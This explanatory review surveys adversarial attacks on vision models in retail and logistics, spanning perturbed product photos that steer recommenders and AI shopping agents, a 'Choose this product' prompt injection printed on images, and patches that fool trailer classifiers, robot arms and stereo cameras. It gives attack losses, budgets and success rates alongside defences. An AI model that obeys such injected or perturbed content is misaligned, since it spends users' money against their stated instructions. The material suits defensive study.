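A visual recommender suggests products without a search query. It represents each user by a list of numbers learned from what they clicked or bought, and each product by a list that depends partly on its photo. It recommends the products whose lists best match the user's. The photo matters most for new products, because the system has little other information about them.

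In *AUV-Fusion*, Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to promote the products with the fewest clicks or purchases. They estimated shoppers' tastes from the histories of 10% of users and trained a small network to turn these tastes into changes to a product photo. An image generator then redrew the photo with these changes. The loss is lower when the redrawn photo stays similar to the original and when its features match the users' tastes.

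The method has no fixed limit on how much it can alter a photo, so Ling and colleagues tested whether people could see the changes. They showed 100 volunteers pairs of photos for five seconds each and asked them to pick the original. The volunteers found this harder than with earlier attacks.

The main measure was the share of users who had the promoted product among their top 20 recommendations. In the best case, on a dataset of men's clothing from Amazon, this share was 4.5%, compared with 1.2% for the strongest earlier attack. The dataset has 34,244 users, so an average promoted product reached about 1,500 of them. With a different recommender on the same products, the share was only 0.63%, compared with 0.56% for the strongest earlier attack.

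Ling and colleagues didn't include the original photos in their comparison, so it isn't clear how much exposure the attack added. Another of their tests suggests that the users' tastes account for only part of the effect. When the generator redrew the photo without the adversarial change, the share was still 2.3%, half of the best result.

A seller wouldn't normally have shoppers' histories, but histories from a different marketplace may be enough. An attack prepared with data from Tradesy, a fashion resale site, still reached 4.3% on the Amazon products.

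### What can a photo change for a shopping agent?

A shopping agent usually sees a screenshot of several products with their titles and prices, then clicks on a product. The seller controls only a small part of that screenshot.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who can show a model any picture while people see the original photo. The model then answers as it normally would, but about the wrong picture. A seller with this power could make a cheap watch look like a luxury one to the model, but couldn't change the price beside it or the information the model already has.

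Adversarial perturbations to a product photo can affect an AI assistant's recommendation. In one example, a user asks which of three luxury watches to buy, and the assistant recommends the attacker's watch because it looks "more premium". The perturbations come from standard attacks on open CLIP models. Reported success rates on commercial models range from 22% to 100%, but these come from tests on mistaken identity and evading content filters, so they are weak evidence of how often a shopping attack would work.

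Sellers also write the product description, and they can alter it together with the photo. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, had GPT-4.1 repeatedly reword a description, checking which product the agent chose after each change. They also perturbed the photo within a budget of 8/255 to move its embedding toward that of a phrase such as "best speaker" and away from that of "skip this". To make the perturbation transfer to other models, they computed each step with 12 CLIP models picked at random from a set of 19.

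In a separate test of the photo alone, the perturbations made GPT-4o mistake one kind of object for another 65.8% of the time. Jiang and colleagues found that changing the photo and text together steered agents, including some running on GPT-4.1, better than earlier attacks did. However, the attacker must see which products the agent chooses on a page with competing products. A seller could do this with a commercial agent by posing as a customer, although frequent tests might attract attention.

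All the products in these tests fitted the request, so the agent could choose any of them. A request with a clear rule, such as "buy the cheapest", should be harder to subvert because the seller can't alter the price on the screen.

### An agent told to buy the cheapest product

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested whether a perturbed photo can make an agent break such a rule. Their attack, PriceBlind, alters the photo of an expensive product by at most 8/255 per pixel value. It minimises two losses together:

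L = L_action + 1.5 · L_dec

The first loss makes the agent click in the right place:

L_action = −Σ wₘ · log Pₘ(click on the expensive product)

The sum runs over the surrogate models m, two open vision-language models called Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6, each with a weight wₘ. P is the probability that a surrogate outputs the coordinates of the expensive product when it receives the altered screenshot and the user's instruction.

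The second loss weakens the link between the photo and a high price:

L_dec = Σ [1 − cos(e_adv, e_cheap) + 0.5 · cos(e_adv, e_orig)]

Here e_adv is the embedding of the altered photo, e_orig is the embedding of the original, and e_cheap is the average embedding of 500 cheap goods, such as pens and plastic containers. The loss falls when the altered photo becomes more similar to the cheap goods and less similar to its original. For example, if similarity to the cheap goods rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and similarity to the original falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the loss for one surrogate falls from 1.3 to 0.65.

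Qian and Kang built 200 scenarios with layouts modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each scenario had one product for $10 to $50 and one for $200 to $2,000. An attack succeeded if the agent selected the expensive one. The table shows the success rates for Mobile-Agent-v2, an open agent that runs on Qwen-VL, and for three commercial models.

| Photo of the expensive product | Mobile-Agent-v2 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
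|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Visible words "Best Deal" | 32% | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| PriceBlind, Qwen-VL as the only surrogate | 76% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| PriceBlind, both surrogates | 82% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

On AppAgent, another open agent, PriceBlind succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 4% for unaltered photos. On Mobile-Agent-v2, random noise of the same size succeeded only 7% of the time, so the pattern of the changes matters. Both losses also contribute, since success on that agent was 45% with only the first and 39% with only the second.

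Each scenario had only two products, so an agent that ignored prices and picked at random would choose the expensive one half the time. The 82% on Mobile-Agent-v2 is well above that, which means the attack steered the agent toward the expensive product. The 35% to 41% on commercial models could simply mean that the perturbation often stopped them from using the prices, without steering them toward the expensive product. That would still cost the user money, but it would help the seller much less on a page with twenty products.

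### Why the price did not protect the buyer

Qian and Kang suggest that the altered photo draws the model's attention away from the price. Attention is the weight that a model gives to each part of its input while it generates an answer. In Qwen-VL, the attack reduced the share of attention on the price text from 28% to 11% and raised the share on the image from 32% to 58%.

Qian and Kang also read the agents' written reasoning in successful attacks. In 45% of these cases, the agent noted the high price but argued that the product was still good value. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it assigned a neighbouring product's price to the expensive one. They caution that these explanations may be rationalisations. Still, the last group suggests that an agent may sometimes choose the expensive product because it has the wrong price for it, rather than because it puts the photo ahead of the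 price.

The attack's success also depended on how the user worded the request. In a supplementary test, it succeeded 68% of the time when the user set a strict limit of $50, 91% when the user asked for something "budget-friendly" and 95% when the user wanted the best deal quickly. Vague requests leave more to the model's judgement, and some agents might choose a $300 product as a good deal even without an attack.

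Agents that read the page's code as well as the screenshot were less vulnerable. Attacks succeeded against them 52% of the time, compared with 82% for agents that saw only the screenshot and 13% for agents that read only the code. An agent that never receives the photo can't be misled by its pixels, so the 13% probably reflects ordinary mistakes or some other feature of the test.

### How far PriceBlind is from a real shop

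The experiment's main weakness is that it assumes the attacker knows the screen layout. The first loss requires the product's coordinates, so Qian and Kang optimised each photo on the screenshot the agent would see, or on an equivalent template. A real seller uploads one photo, which then appears in different places, at different sizes and beside different competing products.

The commercial models also had a much simpler task than a real agent. They received one screenshot and one instruction and returned the coordinates of a single click. A real agent might open the product page, see the price again in the basket and go back. It might make further mistakes, but it would have more chances to detect that a coffee machine costs $500.

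All three commercial models date from 2024, and their developers have released several generations since. Jia and colleagues' captioning tests, described earlier, show that perturbed photos can still mislead newer commercial models. The tests don't show whether those models would ignore a price, so the 35% to 41% can't be used as an estimate for current agents.

### Which defences reduced PriceBlind's success?

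Qian and Kang tested six defences on Mobile-Agent-v2. Accuracy in the table refers to unaltered photos.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG compression at quality 50 | 72% | 94% |
| Slight blur | 68% | 92% |
| Robust-CLIP | 58% | 93% |
| AdPO | 53% | 95% |
| Checking the price before acting | 12% | 88% |
| Checking the price, plus Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% |

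Blur and compression helped little, even though compression at quality 50 leaves visible blocks in many photos. Robust-CLIP and AdPO, which train a model to withstand perturbations, each still let more than half of the attacks through. Qian and Kang suspect that this training prepares a model for large, arbitrary shifts in the embedding, while PriceBlind moves the embedding toward those of ordinary cheap products.

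Checking the price worked far better. In this design, which Qian and Kang call Verify-then-Act, separate software confirms that a purchase meets the user's conditions before the agent may click. The vision-language model can still misjudge the photo, but that error alone can no longer cause a purchase.

The check raised the error rate on unaltered pages from 4% to 12%, so it reduces the total number of errors only when more than about one purchase in ten involves an altered photo. But some errors are worse than others. If most of the new errors are refusals to buy, a user would probably accept several of them to avoid one $500 mistake.

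Qian and Kang report no attack adapted to these defences, but they warn that an attacker could target the software that reads the price from the screen. A seller would find this difficult because the marketplace displays the price outside the photo. A shop could remove the problem by passing the price to the agent as data. No such check is possible when several products meet the user's request equally well.

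### Steering the choice among suitable products

*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) studies this situation in a mock shop that shows five products of the same type, such as five T-shirts, with names and sizes but no prices. Any choice would satisfy the user, so neither a price check nor a filter for harmful actions would detect a problem.

Their attack, PRAC, also perturbs one product photo by up to 8/255, but it doesn't assume that the attacker knows where the photo will appear. This rules out a fixed click as the goal, since the right coordinates change with the position. PRAC uses attention instead:

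maximise the average of log(attention on the seller's photo / attention on the whole screenshot)

The average covers the parts of the model and the words of its answer that depend most on the image. The program also averages over all five positions and regularly swaps the competing products, so the perturbation doesn't depend on one page. If nearly all the attention falls on one photo, the model has little information about the others and tends to choose that one.

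Seip and Hein altered 40 product photos and tested each on 25 different pages. The attacker had full access to the model. The first four rows of the table show how often the agent chose the altered product when given the instructions used to prepare the attack. The last row covers five sets of instructions, most of them adapted from real agents. The direct attack makes the model more likely to write an answer recommending the seller's product.

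| Model | Unaltered | Visible words "Choose this product" | Direct attack | PRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 43.2% | 60.2% | 93.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 44.0% | 62.4% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 23.9% | 78.7% | 97.7% |
| EvoCUA | 21.6% | 35.2% | 59.4% | 75.4% |
| Average over all instructions | 20.7% | 35.5% | 61.1% | 83.7% |

The 20.7% for unaltered photos is about what random choice among five products would give, but the models chose some products more often than others and were often biased towards the first position. PRAC largely overrode that position bias, although it worked better on products that the models already tended to choose.

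On a subset of 12 photos, halving the budget to 4/255 reduced the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 98.6% to 60.3%. Results varied more between models on a mock booking site that showed eight places to stay with their prices and ratings. Agents chose the altered listing 50.5% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% without an attack. The rate was 89.4% for Qwen3-VL but only 25.5% for GLM-4.6V.

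Instructions to the model offered little protection. A system prompt specifying which instructions to trust lowered the attack's success rate by at most 7.5 points. Asking the model to reconsider its choice cut the rate from 93.3% to 66.6% on Qwen3-VL but had almost no effect on GLM-4.6V.

JPEG compression was much more effective. At quality 75, a fairly mild setting, the agents chose the altered product only 19% to 28% of the time, close to chance. When Seip and Hein included compression in the optimisation, success rose to 32% to 53%. Many marketplaces compress uploaded photos, so the 83.7% figure applies only if the file reaches the agent intact.

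PriceBlind lost only ten points under stronger compression. This may be because its optimisation included random resizing, which could have discouraged patterns that depend on exact pixel values. The two experiments used different models and pages, so this explanation is a guess.

### Do these attacks reach models the seller has never seen?

PRAC also worked well on several models that other developers had adapted from the ones it attacked. On two adaptations of Qwen3-VL, photos prepared using the original model succeeded at least 93% of the time with instructions that ask the agent to explain its choice. On a third, Cosmos-Reason2, they succeeded 57.8% of the time. Companies can build shopping agents on these freely available models, and a seller who guesses the right one wouldn't need access to the company's own version to prepare a misleading photo.

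PRAC had almost no effect on the two small commercial models that Seip and Hein tested. They prepared the altered photos on three open models at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the product 25.0% of the time with the altered photo and 21.0% with the unaltered one. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 17.9% of the time with the altered photo and 20.9% with the unaltered one.

The captioning attacks often transfer to commercial models, and PRAC probably differs in this respect because it targets a different part of the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that perturbations which make a model misrecognise a picture transfer well because image encoders have much in common. PRAC targets the attention scores in the language part of the model, which may vary more between models.

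A captioning attack won't necessarily win a seller customers. Seip and Hein also tried an older attack that moves a photo's embedding toward phrases such as "well-designed T-shirt". The agents chose the altered product 19.7% of the time, slightly less than without an attack. Jiang and colleagues had more success with a similar idea, but they used many more CLIP models, searched for phrases that work and also rewrote the description. Making a model mistake an apple for an orange seems easier than making it choose one T-shirt over another.

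### Writing the message in plain sight

A seller can also print words such as "Best Deal" on the photo. Both the model and people read the words correctly, so this isn't an adversarial example in the sense used here. It also needs no surrogate model, gradient or technical skill.

In Qian and Kang's test, the phrase "Best Deal" made the three commercial models choose the expensive product 13% to 19% of the time, more than PriceBlind achieved with one surrogate but much less than with two. In Seip and Hein's test, the phrase "Choose this product" raised the average choice rate from 20.7% to 35.5%, but it hardly affected Kimi-VL, which strongly favoured the first product on the page.

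The message "Choose this product" is an instruction to the agent, a form of prompt injection, and an honest seller would have little reason to put it in a product photo, whereas "Best Deal" is ordinary advertising. Software that reads text in images can find both, and a marketplace could ban words on main photos. A faint perturbation contains no words for the software to find, and a human moderator would probably see only a normal photo or one of slightly poor quality.

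## What has been demonstrated in freight and warehouses?

There is much less evidence for freight and warehouses than for retail. Only one published study seems to attack a model built for a logistics task, and it was done entirely in simulation. The other relevant experiments used laboratory robot arms, depth cameras in a driving test, and photos of factory goods. No published study seems to have tested an adversarial example on a working parcel sorter, label reader or damage scanner.

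### Making an empty trailer look full

Some freight companies use cameras to estimate how full a trailer is, and the estimate can affect planning, routing and billing. *Feasibility of Simulated Adversarial Patch Attacks on Cargo Occupancy Estimation Systems* (Nder and Hedna, 2025) tested whether a patch inside the trailer could mislead such a system. The researchers generated 5,910 images of a 53-foot trailer that was empty, partly full or full, varying the lighting, camera position and cargo. They trained a small classifier, ConvNeXtV2-Atto, on four fifths of the images, and it correctly classified more than 99% of the remaining images in each class.

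The attacker in this study knows the classifier's weights and can stick a patch on a wall, the floor or the cargo, but can't move the camera. Nder and Hedna optimised the patch with differentiable rendering. A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a description of a scene, including its shapes, surfaces, lights and camera. A differentiable renderer also computes how the picture would change if something in the scene changed slightly, such as the colour of one spot on the patch. By the chain rule,

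∂L/∂p = ∂L/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂p

where p is the patch, x′ is the rendered picture and L is the loss. Backpropagation through the classifier gives the first factor, and the renderer gives the second. If a pallet hides part of the patch from the camera, the second factor is close to zero there, so the optimisation concentrates on the parts that the camera can see.

At each step, the program picks a trailer scene and traces rays from the camera to find the visible surfaces. It discards surfaces that are too small or at a glancing angle to the camera, then puts the patch on one of those left. It renders the image, runs the classifier and adjusts the patch to raise the score of the desired wrong answer.

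For comparison, Nder and Hedna also optimised patches by flat pasting. They rendered each trailer once without a patch, then pasted the patch into the image with the right perspective. This takes much less computation, but it leaves out shadows, reflected light and any cargo in front of the patch.

| Attack | Flat pasting | Differentiable rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Empty trailer classified as full | 26.51% | 84.94% |
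| Full trailer classified as empty | 10.11% | 30.32% |

Rendering roughly tripled both success rates. Nder and Hedna conclude that a strong physical attack requires modeling light and geometry. This is plausible, but they don't state whether they tested both kinds of patch on the same fully rendered scenes, so part of the increase could come from differences between the test scenes.

The study also has no control with a plain poster or random noise. A large, high-contrast object on the floor of an empty trailer might look like cargo whatever its pattern. Nder and Hedna note that bigger patches and several patches at once work better, but they don't give the size or number of patches used to get these percentages.

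They suggest that an image is easier to push out of the "empty" class because a patch in an empty trailer only has to add signs of cargo, while one in a full trailer has to outweigh the shapes and textures of cargo still visible across most of the picture. Hiding an object is the easier attack at a checkout, probably because the sticker is on the one object it has to hide.

If the software records an empty trailer as full, the carrier may send it out without freight and pay for a second truck, or charge a customer for unused space. If the software records a full trailer as empty, a planner may send it to collect goods that don't fit, and a shipper who pays by volume pays too little. Nder and Hedna add that this error could help thieves or get goods past an inspection.

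A dishonest shipper would therefore want the harder attack. But the shipper might be satisfied with a result of "partly full", which the test counts as a failure, so 30.32% could understate the billing risk. The easier attack mainly suits someone who wants to disrupt the carrier, and its effect ends when a worker opens the trailer doors.

Nder and Hedna printed nothing and tested no commercial system. They used their own classifier, trained only on simulated trailers like those in the test, so the 84.94% doesn't predict what effect a poster would have in a real trailer.

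### Parcels are hard to inspect even without an attacker

An attack's success rate means little without the system's ordinary error rate. *TAMPAR* (Naumann, Hertlein and colleagues, 2023) reports an ordinary error rate for software that looks for signs of parcel tampering. In its scenario, cameras at a logistics site record the parcel's surfaces, and a delivery worker later photographs a suspicious parcel with a phone. The software locates the parcel's eight corners, flattens each visible side into a square picture and compares it with the stored picture of that side.

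They tested this on 614 photos of 20 parcels, each photo showing three sides. They had altered three of the five relevant sides of each parcel by adding labels, tape or handwriting. The best method correctly classified 81% of sides as altered or unaltered. It flagged 76% of the altered sides, and 91% of the sides it flagged had been altered.

| Change to the parcel | Share detected, easy version | Share detected, hard version |
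|---|---|---|
| New label | 100% | 100% |
| New tape | 58% | 48% |
| Handwriting | 87% | 52% |

A thief who opened and resealed a box would leave new tape, which the software missed about half the time. The thief would therefore have little need for an adversarial patch to avoid detection by this system.

The published figures imply that the software also raised false alarms on about 11% of untouched sides. If errors on the three visible sides are independent, it would flag about 30% of untouched parcels (1 − 0.89³). That rate may be acceptable when a worker already suspects a parcel, as Naumann and colleagues assume, but it would overwhelm staff at a depot that checked every parcel this way. A tampered parcel could also go unnoticed among so many false alarms.

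For damage inspection, the closest attack tests use photos of factory goods. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) tested five standard defect detectors on materials such as carpet, leather and tiles. It measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random defective item a higher defect score than a random good one. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. With a perturbation budget of only 2/255, the AUC on these materials fell to between 0% and 6.6%, so the detectors nearly always gave defective items lower defect scores than good ones.

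That is a severe failure, but the attacker knew the models and changed the image files directly. Someone who ships a dented box can't normally do either. Cardboard also bends, gets wet and collects tape in ways that a ceramic tile doesn't, so the ordinary error rate on parcels may be quite different.

Attacks on label reading face a different obstacle, because the changes to the text must survive printing and scanning. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) describes attacks that made Tesseract, an open-source text reader, output words chosen by the attacker, and some worked after printing and scanning. But changes large enough to survive scanning generally exceeded the noise Tesseract could tolerate. If that happened with a parcel label, the parcel would probably be sorted by hand rather than sent to an address the attacker chose. The test covered documents and a 2018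 version of one program, so it is weak evidence about current label readers.

### A patch that misdirected a robot arm

The best physical evidence relevant to warehouses comes from Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022). In *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, they attacked a UR10e, an industrial arm designed to work beside people, in a setup where the arm takes a card from a person's hand. A camera on the gripper films the card, and a YOLOv3 detector sends the position of the card's centre to a control program. The arm follows the moving card and closes the gripper once the position has been stable for two seconds.

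The researchers used the detector only to find the card, not to keep the arm away from the hand. They could run the test with people because the UR10e has separate safety functions, such as an emergency stop and force limits.

The attackers knew the detector's weights and the rules of the control program. They stuck a printed patch on the card and tried to make the detector report the hand as the card. In simplified form, they minimised

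L = S_card + 1/S_hand

where S_card adds up the detector's scores at the real card and S_hand adds up its scores at the hand. The loss falls when the card becomes harder to detect and the hand looks more like a card. They optimised the patch on 50 photos with different cards, people, distances and backgrounds, and corrected its colours for the difference between the file and a scanned print.

A patch meant to cause any wrong position succeeded in 18 of 20 trials (90%). With a patch aimed at the hand, the gripper hit the hand in five of 20 trials (25%). In the other 15, the gripper closed somewhere else and still missed the card. With only 20 trials, the true rate for hitting the hand could plausibly be from about 9% to 49%.

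The success rates on digital photos are much weaker evidence than the physical trials. Jia, Poskitt and colleagues counted any shift in the card's position as a successful untargeted attack, and all 30 test photos met this standard. The smallest shift was half a pixel in a photo 2,000 pixels wide, but the average was 445 pixels, so most of the errors were probably large.

Those trials had no plain sticker for comparison. Even when the detector drew the right box around a patched card, the gripper sometimes failed to grip the card, perhaps because the predicted position kept jumping. In a warehouse, a missed pick or a stopped line is therefore more likely than a hand injury, which would require the arm to work within reach of people and its other protections to fail.

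Other picking robots may also be harder to mislead than this one, which had a 3D camera but ignored its depth measurements. Most visual grasping systems use both colour and depth, according to *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (2026). Cameras on a robot's wrist also help, because their view changes as the arm moves. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports that this makes flat patches much less effective. An attacker could respond by changing the object itself. In *AdvGrasp*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) deform objects so that gravity twists them harder in the gripper and the grip becomes less stable.

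Newer robots use models that turn camera images directly into movements, but tests of attacks on them are still small. *PASA-KV* (2026) reports ten trials per task on a real tabletop arm. The researchers inserted the adversarial patch digitally into one camera's video instead of printing it. They left a drawer task out of the comparison because the arm failed all ten attempts even without an attack.

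### Stripes that change the measured distance

Robots often measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and d is the shift in pixels. Suppose f is 700 pixels and B is 0.12 metres. A pallet four metres away then produces a shift of 21 pixels.

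A repeating pattern makes the match ambiguous. If stripes on the pallet repeat every 7 pixels, shifts of 14, 21 and 28 pixels line up equally well, so the software could place the pallet at six, four or three metres.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control the distance the software reports. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. They also tested the Intel RealSense D435, two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, and a model that combines stereo with laser measurements. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework.

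None of the systems they list is a warehouse robot. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) suggests that ground robots could be affected, but reports no test on one. The work is still fairly relevant to warehouses, because the gripper in the card experiment carried the same model of RealSense camera. A mobile robot might stop unnecessarily if it perceives a pallet as closer than it is, or hit the pallet if it perceives it as farther away.

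Not every repeated pattern works. In a test in *DepthVanish* (2025), a simple repeated patch seven metres away gave a reading of 7.1 metres. The researchers in Florida and Japan got large errors from simple patterns, so the spacing and the matching method probably matter a great deal.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, points out that striped fences and other regular objects can cause the same error by accident. Warehouses are full of racking, slatted pallets and stacks of identical boxes, so operators have a reason to test for it even if an attack seems unlikely.

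### How a warehouse differs from a shop

Cameras over a conveyor often have a fixed position, steady lighting and a plain background. This consistency makes a strange pattern easier for the operator to notice, but it also lets an attacker optimise a patch for a narrow range of conditions instead of many angles and shadows. Neither side has this advantage in trailers or on doorsteps, where conditions vary more.

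Many logistics systems also have a second source of data besides the camera. A barcode identifies the parcel, and a scale can show that a trailer classified as empty holds several tonnes of freight. Neither helps if the software uses the camera alone for a decision, such as whether a box is damaged.

Repeated access is the attacker's main advantage. A regular shipper can send parcels through the same depot every day and check the tracking record and invoice. But this is a slow way to query a model. A typical attack using the model's full scores needed 11,550 queries, which would take about two months at 200 parcels a day. A typical attack using only labels needed 2.7 million, which would take 37 years. Each query would also need a newly printed pattern. A shipper would do better to prepare a patch on a surrogate model and use the parcels to test a few versions.

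An employee or contractor may be able to film through the real camera, see the model's scores or copy its weights. The robot-arm attack assumed this kind of access. But someone who can reach the control software may also be able to change a record directly, which is easier than designing a patch. A patch makes more sense for an insider who can view the system but not alter it, or who wants the error to look like an ordinary camera mistake.

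## How far does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it the correct labels for the altered images. It makes models much harder to fool with faint perturbations. But the best models on the two most common benchmarks still misread 25% to 30% of images under attack, and most adversarially trained models are less accurate on ordinary photos.

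### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training photos. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed looking for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has altered those photos. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

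min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ denotes the weights of the model f, δ the perturbation, y the correct label and E the average over the training photos. For a photo of wine, the inner maximization finds the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the model still classifies the photo as wine.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training estimates it with projected gradient descent:

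1. Take a batch of labelled photos and add a small random perturbation to each.
2. Keep the weights fixed and take ten steps that raise the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues use a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered photos, using their original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the old ones were tuned to the old weights.

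The ten attack steps account for most of the computation. If a forward pass through the network counts as one unit, the backward pass in ordinary training takes about two, so an ordinary training step takes three. An attack step takes about two units, because its backward pass computes gradients for the pixels but not for the weights. Ten attack steps and one update therefore take 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units, nearly eight times as many as an ordinary training step.

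Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 units of computation for their own version, nine times as many as ordinary training. It uses a loss called TRADES, which also compares the model's outputs on the original and altered photos. The extra computation is needed only during training, so the trained model recognises a product as fast as an ordinary model of the same design.

### How researchers measure robust accuracy

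A weak attack makes any model look robust, so researchers need a common test. The usual one is AutoAttack, which *Auto-ART* (2026) describes as a combination of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent with different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth is Square Attack, the random search described earlier, which can succeed against models that resist the other attacks only because their gradients are uninformative.

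A photo counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose a model gets 94 of 100 photos right before the attacks. If the first attack changes 15 of those answers and the other three together change four more, robust accuracy is 75%.

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks models by this measure. Its leaderboard from late 2020 includes three published defences with 89% to 94% accuracy on ordinary photos and less than 0.3% under AutoAttack. According to *Auto-ART*, the developers of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models and found that the robust accuracy reported for most of them was more than ten percentage points too high.

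AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, because it doesn't adapt to each defence. RobustBench therefore restricts the kinds of defence it accepts. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also points out that when a test uses a single budget, a model can look robust only because the attack failed. Testing several budgets helps to expose this. If a model still recognises most photos when the attacker may change every pixel by any amount, the attack is broken.

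### The best results so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. The most robust ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet all use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training by blocking small deviations of its internal values from their averages. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher ImageNet score for AdvXL, a method for training very large models. The table compares these results with earlier ones. "Clean accuracy" is accuracy on unaltered photos.

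| Benchmark and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training, 2020 leaderboard | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
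| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Much of the progress came from larger models and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic images. They also trained more than 200 models of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of data, and predicted from the results that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% with further scaling. Reaching that level with their methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available.

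The test may explain part of that ceiling. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that their best model had misread, and the team judged that 727 of them no longer clearly showed the labelled object. If people could read every picture the model got right, the three would have averaged about 90% on the whole test. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so this ceiling may not apply to a sharp photo of a wine bottle.

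AdvXL used more than a billion images from the web and a model with a billion parameters. To save computation, Wang and colleagues trained mostly on small images with a one- or two-step attack, then briefly on larger images with a three-step attack. Training still took about 12 times as much computation as it did for the previous best model.

The top scores on RobustBench seem to have stalled since then. Bunzel found that the newest model listed there dated from 2024, although newer models may not have been submitted. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a component for a smaller network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18. It raised the network's accuracy under a set of attacks by five points but modestly lowered its accuracy on unaltered images.

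A large training set doesn't by itself make a model robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ordinary damage such as noise and blur fooled a small DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million images, 28% of the time, and a SigLIP model, trained on 22 billion, 38% of the time. The models differ in more than their data, but the result suggests that a retailer can't assume a model is robust because it was trained on billions of web images.

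### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The robust models' accuracy on unaltered images was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the robust models could be compared only with a similar design. Excluding them reduced the average gap on CIFAR-100 to 14 points and hardly changed the gaps on the other two datasets.

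CIFAR-100 has the same number of photos as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many categories. That may be a warning for shops with thousands of products and few photos of each, though nobody can work out from these benchmarks how much accuracy a supermarket would lose.

Even a small loss of accuracy would matter at a checkout. For lists of 12 items with independent errors, a fall in accuracy from 99% to 97% per item would raise the share of lists with a mistake from 11% to 31%.

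The value of adversarial training therefore depends heavily on how often attacks happen. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model gets 99.5% of clean photos right, and the most robust one gets 93.6%. If the ordinary model got every attacked photo wrong, the robust model would make fewer errors overall only when attackers had altered more than about 7% of the photos. The share is probably far lower at most shops. Adversarial training makes more sense where one successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake, for example when a marketplace approves a counterfeit.

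Look-alike packages also limit how robust a model can be. If photos of two products differ by at most 16 out of 255 at every pixel value, a picture halfway between them is within 8 of both. A model can't give that picture the right label for both products, so it can't be completely robust at 8/255 for this pair. Most packages differ by much more where the text is printed, but a distant or blurry camera reduces the difference.

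Researchers are still trying to reduce the loss in accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a better average of clean and robust accuracy than nine earlier methods on CIFAR-100, using a small network. Another approach, used by MixedNUTS, combines a robust model with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS has the smallest loss on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's comparison and is 4.3 points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

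### Protection from attackers who don't have the model

AutoAttack has full access to the model, which few shoppers or sellers would have. Adversarial training looks much better against transfer attacks. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that AutoAttack succeeded 26% to 28% of the time against four robust ImageNet models, while two common transfer attacks succeeded at most 1.2% of the time.

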